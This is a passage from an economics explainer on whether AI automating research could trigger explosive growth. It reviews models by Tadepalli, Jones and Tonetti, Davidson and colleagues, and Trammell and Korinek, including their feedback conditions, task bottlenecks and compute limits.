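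How much compute limits research depends partly on how much small experiments reveal about large models. If researchers can learn what they need from an experiment a thousandth of the size, they can run a thousand times as many. A fixed advantage like this does not change σ or the conditions for explosive growth. But if AI researchers kept getting better at extrapolating from small experiments, the effective number of experiments could keep rising on the same chips. Chan and colleagues point out that some extrapolation from very small models already works, and conclude that the evidence on whether compute is a bottleneck is mixed.

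In a September 2026 review of the evidence, Cunningham and colleagues call Whitfill and Wu's findings inconclusive and list no newer estimate of σ. The most informative study would randomly assign amounts of labour and compute to research teams. This would be expensive, though AI labour could replace some of the human labour. A cheaper alternative is to ask research managers how much faster they would progress with twice the researchers, with twice the compute, and with both.

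Spending data could also help. At a company that minimises costs, the share of research spending that goes to running AI workers approximates the percentage rise in R for each percentage rise in their number. If the share is 5%, 1% more AI workers raises R by about 0.05%, and doubling their number raises it by only about 3.5%. Companies would have to publish the share regularly because it can change as AI becomes more useful.

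### Investment that responds to returns

So far K has been fixed or has grown at a given rate. *GATE* (2025), a model of the world economy from Epoch AI, instead makes investment in compute depend on the returns on that investment. Its "digital workers" do tasks throughout the economy, and the number on each task equals the compute assigned to it divided by the compute one worker needs. Sytsma's RAND model also needs a parameter to convert compute into workers.

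In GATE, the compute a worker needs depends on how much training the model has had. A model with too little training for a task can sometimes still do it by computing for longer, for instance by generating many solutions and choosing the best. At the upper end of the range GATE considers for this trade-off, a model with a tenth of the training a task ideally requires needs 100 times as much compute per worker, so the same chips run a hundredth as many workers. If the shortfall is much larger, no amount of extra computing is enough. Using compute for training can therefore increase the number of workers later, even though it leaves less for running them now.

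The stock of compute changes in three ways:

- Spending adds new chips, at a cost per chip that rises steeply if the economy tries to expand too quickly. A new chip factory takes about two years to build and bring into production.
- About 30% of the existing stock wears out or becomes obsolete each year.
- Research improves both hardware and software, with returns that diminish as each approaches a physical or mathematical limit.

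Better software takes effect faster than better hardware because it improves every chip already installed, not just new ones. Suppose an economy has 100 units of compute, loses 30% of its stock each year, and buys 30 units a year to replace the loss. If new chips become twice as powerful, the same budget brings the stock to 130 units after one year and 166 after three, and the stock gradually approaches 200. If software becomes twice as efficient, the existing stock does the work of 200 units immediately.

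A hypothetical planner then decides how to divide the economy's output between consumption, chips, hardware research, software research and other capital, and how to divide compute between training and running AI. The planner aims to maximize consumption over time, with future consumption counting for somewhat less, and so puts money into whichever investment has the highest return. For example, the planner buys more chips when a shortage is holding back production, but favors software research when chips are plentiful but inefficient.

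Many growth models assume instead that an economy invests a fixed share of its output. Cunningham and colleagues similarly assume in their extended model that 1% more output brings 1% more investment in compute and data. This assumption makes a model easier to solve, but it means that better AI can raise investment only by raising output. Suppose output grows 3% a year, and a dollar buys 30% more computation each year. If 1% of output always goes to chips, yearly purchases of computation rise about 18-fold in ten years. If higher returns raise that share to 5%, purchases rise about 93-fold. A fixed share can also be too high, because the economy keeps spending it on chips after their returns have fallen.

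Recent spending fits a responsive model better. OpenAI's compute budget roughly tripled in a year, which could not have happened if it had been a fixed share of world output. But GATE's planner is idealised, since it has perfect foresight in the basic version and faces none of the conflicts between competing companies. Optional settings make the planner uncertain about how much compute is needed for automation, or make it undervalue research whose benefits go to others. GATE also leaves out shortages of training data and productivity gains that do not come from AI.

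GATE does not count virtual researchers separately. Its hardware and software research is driven by spending, so digital workers speed up that research only by making the economy richer and investment in AI more worthwhile. A laboratory that assigns its AI workers directly to AI research has a much faster feedback loop, which GATE could miss even if it forecast investment correctly.

Investment also depends on the returns people expect. Cunningham and colleagues note that outside investors, rather than customers, finance most of the spending at AI laboratories. The number of virtual researchers could therefore grow for several years before they produce enough to cover their costs. It could also stop growing because investors lose confidence while the technology is still improving.

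## Research tasks that only humans can do

More chips and better software give a laboratory more AI labour, but that labour can't complete tasks that only humans can do. The models described so far mostly treat research as a single kind of work. In *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (2019), Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones instead divide both production and research into many tasks, some of which machines can do. Jones (2025) explains that in this approach, AI is the latest stage in more than 200 years of automation, which began with textile looms and steam engines and may one day extend to researchers.

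The tasks are complements: the elasticity of substitution between them (σ) is below 1, so plenty of one cannot make up for a shortage of another. A drug project, for example, requires choosing a target, designing a molecule and running a clinical trial. If AI cuts the design stage from a year to a day, the project still has to wait for the trial. Tasks whose productivity rises slowly take up a growing share of the total cost and eventually determine the overall rate of progress, which economists call a Baumol effect. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, calls such tasks "weak links". Someone with a desktop computer has 100 million times as many transistors as people had access to in the 1970s, but is not 100 million times as productive, because a person still has to decide which matrix to invert and which hypothesis to test.

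In task models, AI and human labour are perfect substitutes within a task that AI can do, but complements across tasks. A researcher can therefore compete with AI at writing code and also become more valuable at choosing experiments, because AI has made code easier to produce.

In the 2019 model, the productivity of people and machines at each task is constant, and the modeller decides how quickly machines take over new tasks. Bottlenecks may hold growth down, but growth can explode if AI fully automates both goods production and research. Later modellers try to explain the pace of automation and work out what happens before it is complete.

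### How people and AI divide the work

Tadepalli applies the task approach to AI research. *Capability*, α, is the share of research tasks that AI can do. This α is unrelated to the exponent α in Tritsaris's equation. *Efficiency* is the amount of work that one unit of compute does on those tasks. Multiplying efficiency by the stock of compute gives X, the total AI labour in human equivalents, which is ψV in the earlier notation. H is again the number of human researchers, which Tadepalli calls L.

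To get the most research, the company spreads AI labour evenly over the tasks that AI can do, so each of them gets X/α, and people cover the rest, each of which gets H/(1−α). As long as AI's tasks get more labour than the human-only tasks, nobody should leave a human-only task to help with the others. This is the case whenever α is below X/(H+X), and research effort is then

R = [α^(1/σ) X^ρ + (1−α)^(1/σ) H^ρ]^(1/ρ), with ρ = (σ−1)/σ

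Above that threshold, some people should also work on the tasks AI can do, until every task gets the same amount of labour. R is then H + X, as in the additive case described earlier. For example, if a laboratory has 100 people and AI equivalent to another 100, the threshold is 50%. If AI can do 80% of the tasks, 40 people do the 20% that only humans can do, the other 60 work alongside AI on the rest, and R is 200.

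At σ = 0.5, the formula for the region below the threshold becomes

R = 1 / [α²/X + (1−α)²/H]

The table gives research effort for one human researcher (H = 1).

| Share of tasks AI can do | X = 10 | X = 100 | X = 1,000 | X without limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 3.6 | 4.0 | 4.0 | 4 |
| 90% | 11 | 55 | 93 | 100 |
| 99% | 11 | 101 | 926 | 10,000 |

When AI can do half the tasks, increasing AI labour from 10 to 1,000 raises research effort by only 10%. Keeping AI labour at 10 but raising the share of tasks AI can do to 90% triples research effort. Raising the share further, to 99%, adds almost nothing because the laboratory is already getting nearly the full value of all its labour, so it needs more AI labour to increase research effort further.

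With σ at 0.5, the tasks behave like stages that follow one another, and R is inversely proportional to the total time they take. If AI does half of them instantly, the total time halves. The human researcher can also put twice as much effort into each remaining task, which halves the time again and gives the limit of 4 in the top row.

In general, unlimited AI labour raises R to

H / (1−α)^(1/(1−σ))

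This ceiling is very sensitive to σ. If AI can do 90% of the tasks, the ceiling is 10 times the human workforce at σ = 0, 27 times at σ = 0.3, 100 times at σ = 0.5, and about 370 times at σ = 0.61, the value in Tadepalli's calibration.

The value of hiring people also depends on the share of research tasks that AI can do. Suppose AI supplies ten times as much labour as people (X = 10). If AI can do half of the tasks (α = 50%), 1% more people would raise research by 0.91%, and 1% more AI labour would raise it by 0.09%. If AI can do 90% of the tasks, the figures are 0.11% and 0.89%. The amounts of labour are therefore not enough to tell whether a laboratory depends mostly on its people or on its AI.

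### Two conditions for self-sustaining acceleration

AI progress feeds back into AI research by increasing both X and α. In Tadepalli's model, A is the level of AI technology and follows the usual idea production function. As A rises, AI labour grows in proportion to A^η and the human-only share of tasks, 1−α, shrinks in proportion to A^(−ε). (Tadepalli's symbol for ε is μ.) The number of people and the stock of compute are fixed. Progress keeps accelerating only if both of these conditions hold:

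- Efficiency: λη/β > 1
- Capability: λε / [(1−σ)β] > 1

The efficiency condition is the same feedback condition as in the models with one kind of research work. The capability condition requires the ceiling on R to rise fast enough. Tadepalli calls the two ratios returns because one measures how many times AI labour doubles when cumulative research effort doubles, and the other measures the same for the ceiling. The lower return alone determines the long-run outcome.

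If only efficiency improves quickly, AI labour becomes abundant on the tasks AI can do, and the human-only tasks limit research. If only capability improves quickly, a fixed amount of AI labour is spread over more and more tasks. R can never exceed H + X, so research slows as ideas get harder to find. Tadepalli compares efficiency gains to population growth in the older models, since both increase the number of researchers.

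In this model, α never reaches 100%, but research can still accelerate without end if the human-only share shrinks fast enough. Even if the condition for this isn't met, AI can contribute a lot. In the table above, raising α from 50% to 90% triples research effort even if the efficiency return is below 1. This speed-up would be large, but it would fade as ideas became harder to find.

### Estimating the two returns

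Efficiency returns are 0.92/0.86, or 1.07, with a 95% interval of 0.45 to 2.52. This is the ratio given earlier for AI software. The 0.92 is an average of estimates that disagree widely. In log units per year, Tadepalli takes 1.17 from the falling price of running open models at a fixed test score, 0.99 from the training of language models and 0.92 from computer vision. The fourth estimate, 0.09, comes from a study that retrained older designs with and without particular innovations, and it leaves out improvements whose benefit depends on scale. Using only the highest estimate would give a return of 1.36, and using only the lowest would give 0.10.

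Capability is harder to measure because nobody has published a full list of AI research tasks with a record of which ones AI can do. Tadepalli uses task length instead, and makes four assumptions:

1. The difficulty of a task is the time a skilled person needs for it.
2. At any moment, AI can do every task up to a certain length and none beyond it.
3. Each task counts in proportion to the hours it takes.
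4. The distribution of long tasks has a Pareto tail, so each doubling of the length AI can handle removes the same fraction of the remaining human-only work.

For the length AI can handle, Tadepalli uses the length of task that AI completes half the time, which METR calls the time horizon. It has recently grown by 1.93 log units a year. The lengths of 96 tasks in METR's own test suite give a tail index of 1.31, which means that each doubling of the horizon removes about 60% of the remaining human-only work. Software accounts for 46% of the horizon's growth. The rest comes from growth in computing power, which has to be left out because the model holds compute fixed. Hence

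capability return = (1.31 × 0.46 × 1.93) / [(1−0.61) × 0.86] ≈ 3.5

Tadepalli's figure, calculated from unrounded inputs, is 3.45 (95% interval 0.60 to 8.22). Each doubling of cumulative research effort divides the human-only share by about 2.5 and multiplies the ceiling on research by about 11.

Tadepalli then ran 200,000 simulations that varied all six inputs within published ranges. Both conditions held in 49% of them, only the capability condition in 37%, only the efficiency condition in 7%, and neither in 7%. Tadepalli warns that 49% is not the probability of a runaway acceleration. The figure depends on the ranges chosen for the inputs, and a result near one half is unsurprising when the efficiency return is so close to 1.

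The finding that efficiency is the tighter constraint is more robust, since efficiency had the lower return in 80% of the simulations. Knowing the true rate of efficiency progress would remove 45% of the uncertainty about the outcome, compared with 24% for all the other inputs together. Of the simulations in the fastest fifth for efficiency progress, 85% accelerated without end, while none in the slowest fifth did.

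The capability return also stays above 1 at a much lower σ. It would be about 1.9 at σ = 0.3 and 1.35 at σ = 0. A different tail index could reduce the return further. At 0.52, the lowest value Tadepalli considers, the return is 1.4 at the baseline σ but only about 0.5 at σ = 0.

A reader might reasonably put little weight on the 3.45 figure itself, because the calibration implies extremely fast automation.

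The human-only share of AI research would fall by about 92% a year, including the part of the decline that comes from computing power. If half the work required people in January, only 4% would require them a year later. The tail index is the most likely weakness in this estimate, because the mix of task lengths in a test suite reflects what its designers chose to include rather than how researchers spend their time. Test tasks also need a clear way of scoring the result, and there is rarely one for choosing what to investigate.

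Other limits could bias the result in either direction. The efficiency data run from April 2024 to November 2025, but the staff data start in late 2022. The model leaves out compute for experiments. It also treats AI that is better than any human at a task only as more efficient at it, which excludes an explosion driven by superhuman judgement about which ideas to pursue. If AI automates research completely, a different model would be needed.

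### Automation in past growth

Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, apply the task approach to the whole US economy. Machines and workers both improve over time, at different rates for different tasks, and a firm automates a task once a machine becomes the cheaper way to do it. At that moment the machine and the worker cost the same, so the switch itself adds nothing to productivity. The gain comes later, because machines go on improving faster than people do. In their accounting,

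productivity growth = baseline + capital share × (machine improvement − worker improvement)

The baseline is the productivity growth that comes from workers improving at their tasks and from every other source except better machines. Productivity, meaning output relative to the combined input of capital and labour, grew by 1.2% a year in the US private business sector between 1950 and 2023. Jones and Tonetti find that machines improved at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than workers. With an average capital share of 0.35, this difference accounts for about 1.3 percentage points of annual productivity growth, which leaves a slightly negative baseline.

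Jones and Tonetti also ask what would have happened if firms had stopped automating new tasks in 1950 while existing machines kept improving. At least 87% of productivity growth would have disappeared, because the tasks that people still do would soon have limited the gains from better machines. The estimate has changed with the assumptions. Markus' Academy's *Past Automation and Future AI* (2026), a summary of a talk they gave in February, puts automation's contribution at around half of past growth. Their slides from January, which use σ = 0.5 instead of 0.3, put it at 134%, which implies that productivity would have fallen without new automation.

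The weakest part of the accounting is the measure of automation. Jones and Tonetti had ChatGPT's Deep Research tool list the essential tasks in each sector and estimate how far machines had taken over each one at different dates. By this measure, machines did 33% of tasks in 1950 and 81% in 2023, so they took over about 1.7% of the remaining tasks each year. Jones and Tonetti call the measurement "heroic" and plan to repeat it. If the true rate were half as high, the minimum lead of machines over workers would fall from 3.6 points a year to 0.1, and the accounting would no longer show that automation drove growth.

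There is better evidence that σ is below 1. Jones and Tonetti cite a survey in which estimates of σ between capital and labour average 0.3, and other studies that find 0.4 to 0.7. These are upper limits for σ between tasks, because firms can also replace labour by automating more tasks. The share of US business income that goes to computers also suggests that σ is below 1. It fell from about 4.3% around 2000 to 3.0%, even though computing power grew enormously. If computing could easily replace other inputs, its share should have risen.

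When σ is low, even perfect automation of a few tasks raises output only modestly. Software is about 2% of the economy. If AI did everything that software now does, infinitely well, and nothing else changed, output would rise by less than 1% at σ = 0.3. Doing the same for all cognitive work, which Jones and Tonetti take to be a third of the economy, would raise output by a little under a fifth at that σ. For cognitive work, the gain would be 50% at σ = 0.5, and output would more than triple at σ = 0.75. These figures leave out any effect on research.

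### Automating goods and ideas together

Jones and Tonetti let research determine the pace of automation. They set λ = 1 and β = 3 and assume that a fixed share of output pays for research. New ideas improve machines much more than they improve workers, so machines take over more tasks. This raises output, which pays for more research.

The model assumes that research uses the same mix of goods as all other output. Machines therefore take over research tasks as fast as production tasks, and the model has no separate count of virtual researchers. This simplifies the mathematics but rules out the case most of the AI literature is about, in which AI automates software research years before it can wire a house.

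The strength of the feedback is

Φ = (λ/β) × [θ_L + θ_K × (capital share / labour share)]

θ_L and θ_K are the percentage gains in the productivity of workers and machines from a 1% larger stock of ideas. When Φ is below 1 and the population grows at a rate n, long-run growth is nΦ/(1−Φ). When it is above 1, growth is explosive even with a constant population.

Two scenarios use different values of θ_K. One assumes that machines continue to improve 3.6 percentage points a year faster than workers, as they have in the private business sector. The other assumes that the gap across the whole economy is 9.5 points, as it has been in the computer industry. In the March 2026 version of the paper, Φ is 0.95 in the business scenario and 2.06 in the computer scenario. With population growth of 1% a year, a Φ of 0.95 implies long-run growth of 19% a year, but the economy takes well over a century to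 reach that rate. If Φ were 0.90, the long-run rate would be 9%.

Whether growth eventually explodes also depends on whether machines can do the last few tasks. If they can eventually do everything, growth explodes in both scenarios. If people must always do 5% of tasks, infinitely productive machines on the other 95% would raise output only about 3.6-fold when the elasticity of substitution between tasks (σ) is 0.3. Growth would then fall to the rate at which people improve, which Jones and Tonetti set at 0.5% a year. In the business scenario, growth is almost identical in the two cases for the next 75 years, so data from the coming decades might not be enough to tell them apart.

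### Projections to the middle of the century

The newest projections, in Jones's slides from May 2026, are for scenarios called "Continuing the Past" and "Moore's Law Everywhere". In the first, growth rises from 2.0% a year to 3.0% late in the century, and income per person is 4% above its old trend in 2040 and 15% above it in 2060.

In the "Moore's Law everywhere" scenario, where machines throughout the economy improve as fast as computers, growth is 4.7% near the start of the simulation, 7.3% in 2030 and 13.0% in 2040, when income is 3.2 times its old trend. In the March version, income in this scenario becomes infinite before 2060 unless people must always do some essential tasks. The simulation starts around 2020, but actual growth did not jump to 4.7% then, so the dates are best read as years since this faster improvement began.

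Some of Jones and Tonetti's results are more stable across versions than others. In the January version, with σ at 0.5, the baseline Φ was 1.40, which makes growth explosive, but only after about 178 years. In the March version, with σ at 0.3, growth in the corresponding scenario was not explosive. Yet the projected gain in income by 2060 fell only from 19% to 13%, and in May it was 15%. Whether growth ever explodes can therefore matter little for the next few decades. The fast scenario is less settled, since its projected growth rate for 2040 rose from 9.6% to 13.0% between March and May.

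Jones also thinks it possible that AI will not raise growth at all. Electricity, computers and the internet each automated a lot of work while US growth stayed near 2%. Perhaps growth would have slowed without them, and AI will likewise only keep it from slowing. Even if incomes rise slowly, AI could still have large and harmful effects. Jones expects AI to change the world much more between 2015 and 2045 than the internet did between 1990 and 2020. He also argues that weak links may make the harms arrive sooner, because an attacker needs to break only one link, such as the financial system's software.

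### Whether automation will be faster

These projections are far below what many people in AI expect. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, attributes the gap largely to weak links, which economists regard as a serious constraint on growth. Bayesian Investor (2026), in *weak links and limits to economic growth*, a blog post written after a talk by Jones, thinks the main disagreement is instead about how quickly machines take over tasks. Bayesian Investor predicts growth of at least 30% a year by 2040, compared with 13% in the fastest scenario.

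Jones and Tonetti's equations allow a comparison of the two explanations. In terms of historical data,

Φ ≈ [worker improvement + automation rate/(1−σ)] / output growth

Φ is about 1 when workers improve by 0.5% a year, the automation rate is 1.7%, output grows by 3% and σ is 0.3. Raising the automation rate to 4%, roughly the computer industry's rate, doubles Φ. Doubling it by raising σ instead would require a σ of about 0.7, the top of the range of estimates. Weak links therefore matter a great deal, but AI can change the pace of automation more easily than it can change them.

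Bayesian Investor expects a break with the past for several reasons. About a decade ago, AI research moved from systems built for one task to systems whose learning carries over to others, so a long tail of tasks that resist automation need not persist. Jones and Tonetti's data end between 2017 and 2023, so they could hardly show this. METR's time horizons have also risen quickly, and other tests of cognitive work show a similar pattern.

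Bayesian Investor extends this argument to physical work and expects robots to match a typical person at general labour around the end of this decade. In this view, robot software can now learn well enough and mainly needs more data and compute, and the remaining hardware problems are ordinary engineering. Jones and Tonetti expect people to keep some tasks for at least several decades, such as calming a confused dementia patient at night or rewiring a renovated building. Bayesian Investor thinks AI will outperform people by about 2030 at any of these tasks that growth requires.

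If people still did 19% of tasks in 2023, reducing that share to 1% by 2030 would require an automation rate of about 42% a year, ten times the computer industry's historical rate of 4.2%. The same reduction would take 70 years at 4.2% a year and more than 170 years at 1.7%, although in the model the rate rises over time.

In Tadepalli's calibration, software progress alone removes about 69% of the human-only share of AI research each year, so such rates are at least conceivable for some work. But Jones and Tonetti try to measure which tasks firms hand over to machines, and firms do not yet hand over a task that AI completes half the time in a test. Jones gives the example of self-driving cars, which are still spreading more than 20 years after DARPA, the American defence research agency, held its 2005 race for them. The objection is therefore strong for work that people do on computers,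 where a new system can reach every user at once. It is much weaker for care, construction and other physical work, where somebody has to build and install the machines and there is less evidence of general ability.

Bayesian Investor also argues that σ stops mattering once the weak links no longer involve human labour. This goes too far, because a low σ would still let any scarce input hold back the rest, and Bayesian Investor expects limits such as energy after 2030. But a shortage of energy, unlike a shortage of human labour, can ease as the economy grows, because investment can add power stations.

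## Automated research and the wider economy

Energy is one of several limits on AI that economic growth can ease. Davidson and colleagues include such effects in a growth model with four kinds of work: producing goods and services, research on AI software, research on computer hardware, and research on everything else. AI does a given share of the tasks in each, and people do the rest.

### Two feedback loops

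The technological loop runs through software and hardware. Better software lets each chip do more AI work, and better hardware lets each dollar buy more computing power. Both make more virtual researchers available in every field, so a new chip design can speed up medical research as well as further work on chips. A medical discovery doesn't directly speed up chip research, though it can help indirectly by making the economy richer.

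In the economic loop, higher output pays for more chips, which run more AI workers, which in turn produce more output and do more research. An economy without AI can also reinvest its output in machines, but scarce labour limits how much those machines add to output. AI weakens this limit by doing some of the human workers' tasks.

Cunningham and colleagues point out that the economic loop can also operate inside one company, with revenue in place of national output. A better model brings in revenue, which pays for the chips and data to train the next one. This can speed up AI progress even if national output barely changes.

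### The condition for explosive growth

In the model of Davidson and colleagues, growth is explosive if

fY + fS/βS + fH/βH + fA/((1−α)βA) > 1

- fY, fS, fH and fA are the shares of workers' former tasks that AI does in goods production, software research, hardware research and general research.
- βS, βH and βA are idea difficulty in the three research fields.
- 1−α is the labour share, the part of national income that goes to workers before AI takes over any tasks. (This α is capital's share of income, not the exponent or the capability measure of earlier sections.)

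The duplication exponent, λ, is 1. For any other value, β/λ would replace each β.

The terms add up the feedback from a 1% rise in the economy's total AI labour. If AI does a share f of the tasks in a field, 1% more AI labour raises the work done there by f%.

- In software research, this eventually improves software by fS/βS%, and every chip can do that much more AI work.
- In hardware research, it improves hardware by fH/βH%, so the same spending buys that much more computing power.
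- In goods production, output rises by fY% once ordinary capital has grown in step, which pays for fY% more chips.
- In general research, productivity rises by fA/βA%. Higher productivity also pays for more ordinary capital, so output rises by more than productivity does. With a labour share of 0.6, a 1% gain in productivity eventually raises output by 1/0.6, or 1.67%.

If the sum is above 1, the initial 1% leads to more than 1% of extra AI labour, which then leads to a still larger increase. If the sum is below 1, each round is smaller than the last.

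Based on Bloom and colleagues' estimates and a 2024 study of progress in language models, βS is about 1, βH 0.2 and βA 3.1. With a labour share of 0.6, the four kinds of work contribute:

| Kind of work | If AI does every task | If AI does 5% of tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Goods production | 1.00 | 0.05 |
| Software research | 1.00 | 0.05 |
| Hardware research | 5.00 | 0.25 |
| General research | 0.54 | 0.03 |

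Full automation of everything would bring the sum to 7.54, so if AI did the same share of tasks everywhere, growth would become explosive at a share of 1/7.54, or about 13%. The threshold would be about 17% if AI did only software and hardware research tasks, and 20% if it did only hardware research tasks. Fully automating software research alone would only just reach the boundary, with a sum of 1, and software would then keep improving at a constant rate.

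*Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, a later column on the model by Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, says that automating a hardware research task has about ten times the effect of automating a task in goods production. But the condition gives a factor of five. The column's figure may come from the ratio between hardware research and general research, which is 9.3.

Growth speeds up well before the threshold. If the sum is 0.5, an initial 1% increase in AI labour leads to a further 0.5%, then 0.25% and so on, for a total of 2%. If the sum is 0.9, the total is 10%. Davidson and colleagues calculate that automating 8% of tasks would be enough to double the economy's long-run growth rate.

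### Explosive AI progress without explosive output

AI labour could grow explosively while economic output stayed the same if AI did 17% of software and hardware research but no goods production or general research. In this model, if AI did even a small share of that other work, output would eventually grow explosively too. It might not in an economy where the tasks people do limit output.

Cunningham and colleagues describe a related case in which "narrow" capabilities, which help AI improve its own algorithms, are separate from "broad" ones, which are useful across the economy. AI research needs only the narrow ones to accelerate. Better algorithms might improve broad capabilities less and less if, for example, AI companies lacked data on how people do other jobs. The division could also be between tasks whose results are easy to check, such as coding and much of mathematics, and those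 whose results are hard to check. Cunningham and colleagues call the clean division a strong simplification, since progress on the easier tasks may eventually spread to the others.

### A singularity within six years

In one simulation by Davidson and colleagues, calibrated to recent trends in AI progress, AI does all software research and 5% of the tasks in the other three kinds of work. The simulated economy reaches a singularity within six years, meaning that output in the equations becomes infinite.

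The sum in this scenario is 1.33. Software research contributes 1, and the other three add 0.33, three-quarters of it from hardware research. Without that 0.33, growth would not be explosive, so a small amount of automation elsewhere matters greatly once AI can do all software research.

The date is much less certain than the direction, because it also depends on how fast software and hardware initially improve and how quickly investment responds. Davidson and colleagues say that output may take many decades to become infinite if the sum is only slightly above 1. Ord's argument about generation time implies that delays in each round, such as the time needed to build a chip factory, could also postpone or prevent the singularity.

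Ord also finds the model too cautious in one respect, because it lets research make AI cheaper to run but not more intelligent. Real developers can pursue both, so Ord regards this kind of model as something of a lower bound.

### Where the automation shares come from

The model takes the four automation shares as given, so it cannot predict when AI will do 5% or 13% of tasks. Measuring the shares also takes more than counting tasks, because under the model's assumptions a task counts in proportion to what employers pay for it. If AI can do 13% of the entries in a list of job duties, but those entries account for only 3% of pay, the relevant share is 3%.

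Cunningham and colleagues estimate the strength of today's software loop without using task shares. They measure capability on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many AI tests. For AI progress to accelerate without growth in staff or compute, a one-point gain on the index would have to make AI research at least 15% more productive. Their rough estimate is 9% per point for the period since coding agents appeared, and they think the figure has been rising.

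At 9%, the software loop has about 60% of the strength it needs. In this version of the model, a company's economic loop could supply the other 40% if 1% more training compute and data brought in 0.4% more revenue and the company raised its investment in proportion. There is little evidence on the 0.4% figure.

### The hardware estimate

Most of the sum of 7.54 comes from hardware, so the βH value of 0.2 deserves particular scrutiny. Trammell and Korinek explain that it comes from chip efficiency doubling about every 18 months while the semiconductor research workforce grew only a fifth as fast. This calculation attributes the whole improvement to semiconductor researchers. If advances in optics, chemistry and software also contributed, hardware ideas are harder to find than 0.2 implies. The table shows the results for higher values of βH.

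| βH | Threshold, all work | Threshold, software and hardware research | Threshold, hardware research alone | Sum in the six-year scenario |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 13% | 17% | 20% | 1.33 |
| 0.4 | 20% | 29% | 40% | 1.20 |
| 1 | 28% | 50% | 100% | 1.13 |
| 3.1 | 35% | 76% | none | 1.09 |

The threshold for hardware research alone depends almost entirely on this estimate, but the threshold for the whole economy depends less on it. Even if hardware research were as difficult as general research, AI would need to do only 35% of all tasks to reach it. Growth in the six-year scenario would still be explosive, but the sum would be 1.09, so the singularity could come much later.

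The software estimate matters more in that scenario. With βH at 0.2, the sum stays above 1 as long as βS is below about 1.5, but Tadepalli's range for software research extends to about 2.2.

### Enough compute

Each automation share measures AI's full contribution only if there is enough compute to run AI on every task it can do. Trammell and Korinek estimate that, if AI software were as capable and efficient as the human brain, the Nvidia chips that existed in early 2026 could run about 10 million virtual researchers. The world has about the same number of human researchers.

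That would transform research but not production. The world has more than three billion workers, so doing 5% of their work would take over 150 million AI workers. If the stock of chips kept doubling every ten months, it would take more than three years to grow enough to run that many. Better software could shorten that time, but with today's chips, AI could not do 5% of all work at the start of the six-year scenario.

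Software research also needs compute for experiments. Suppose labour and experiments have equal weight, as in the earlier allocation example, and let x be the fraction of growth in AI labour that comes from better software. The rest comes from more compute, so experiments grow 1−x times as fast as AI labour. With βS = 1 and full automation,

x = 0.5 + 0.5(1−x)

which gives x = 0.67. Software's contribution therefore falls from 1 to 0.67, and the sum in the six-year scenario falls from 1.33 to 0.99, just short of explosive growth. If labour's weight is 0.7 instead of 0.5, the sum is 1.10. The need for experiments does less damage here than in a model with fixed compute, because a growing economy can buy more chips. It is still enough to change the result.

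### Bottlenecks between tasks

The assumption that lowers the thresholds the most is an elasticity of substitution, σ, of 1 between tasks. At that value, 1% more AI labour raises output by f%, no matter how abundant AI already is. Davidson and colleagues acknowledge that this rules out bottlenecks from tasks that only people can do.

With σ at 0.5, each extra 1% of AI labour adds less to output as AI becomes plentiful. If AI does 13% of tasks and every task at first gets the same amount of work, another 1% of AI labour raises output by 0.13%. Once AI labour has grown tenfold, another 1% raises output by only 0.015%. If this happened in all four kinds of work, the sum would fall from about 1 to 0.11, and the acceleration would stop soon after it began.

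Davidson and colleagues therefore extend the model to let AI take over more tasks as time passes. They find that growth can still be explosive if it does so fast enough. In the example with σ at 0.5, AI's task share would have to rise as follows to keep its contribution from shrinking:

| Growth in AI labour | Share of tasks AI must do |
|---|---|
| None | 13% |
| Tenfold | 32% |
| Hundredfold | 60% |
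| Thousandfold | 83% |

With bottlenecks, 13% is enough to start an acceleration but not to sustain it. AI labour could grow a thousandfold within a decade if recent trends in chips and software continued, but to sustain the acceleration, AI would also have to take over most of people's work in that time. Whether that is possible depends on what determines the pace of automation. Jones and Tonetti try to explain that pace as a result of research, as does Tadepalli.

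### Automating research alone

Trammell and Korinek are more cautious about research automation, although their mathematics is much the same. They first treat all research as one field. In that case, as with the OECD's formula, fully automating research while production still needs people would raise long-run growth only modestly.

Davidson and colleagues' condition leads to the same conclusion, since full automation of general research contributes only 0.54 to a sum that must reach 1. The two models also give the same figure for how much production AI would have to automate in addition to research. In Trammell and Korinek's version, with all research automated and β at 3.1, workers' share of income from production has to fall below 1/3.1, or 32%. If that share starts at 60%, AI would have to automate about 46% of production tasks, which is also the amount needed to raise the sum in Davidson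 and colleagues' condition from 0.54 to 1.

Much of the difference in their conclusions comes from treating software and hardware separately. Trammell and Korinek also separate the two when they list reasons why automated research might cause an explosion after all. Another reason they give is that AI companies can copy their best researcher. Ekerdt and Wu's correction for ability implies a β of 1.7, which would raise the contribution of general research from 0.54 to 0.98. Large AI systems might also duplicate less work than people do, because their parts can exchange information far faster than separate human brains can.

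Trammell and Korinek also give reasons why automated research might disappoint. One is that some knowledge comes from making and using things. An aircraft manufacturer, for example, learns from building aircraft and from how they perform in service. If research needs such information, then research can eventually grow no faster than the economy that generates that information, however many virtual researchers there are.

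The incentive to pay for research could weaken too. A company profits from an invention until somebody produces a better one. If AI makes inventions arrive ever faster, each earns money for a shorter time, and at some point the next one is no longer worth its cost. Trammell and Korinek cite a model by Aghion and colleagues in which partly automating research slows growth for this reason. The argument applies to companies that need to recover their costs. It applies less to governments, or to an AI company that uses its own discoveries before competitors can copy them.

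Even a temporary acceleration could have permanent effects. The US spends less than 2% of its output on information-processing equipment, so research could use far more computing power before the economy struggled to supply it. Before then, virtual researchers might work out how to automate production.

Trammell and Korinek consider automated production the more reliable source of rapid growth, because it depends much less on how hard ideas are to find. If machines can replace workers and technology improves at a steady rate, the growth rate rises exponentially, so output grows faster than exponentially but remains finite at every date. Ord shows that models in which growth depends on a power of A leave out this middle case.

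Scarce natural resources would slow such growth but not necessarily prevent it. If a constant 5% of income went to resources and the rest to machines, each percentage point of productivity growth would support 20% annual growth in output, compared with 1.5% in an economy where a third of income goes to capital.

### The case for broad automation

Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D* (2025), by Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett, argues that research will not be AI's main contribution to growth at any stage. US labour productivity grew by about 1.9% a year between 1988 and 2022. Official estimates credit private research with 0.2 percentage points of this, and Erdil and Barnett add about as much for public research, which brings research's share of the growth to 20%. About half of the growth came from more capital per worker, and the rest from sources such as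 better management and the spread of existing knowledge.

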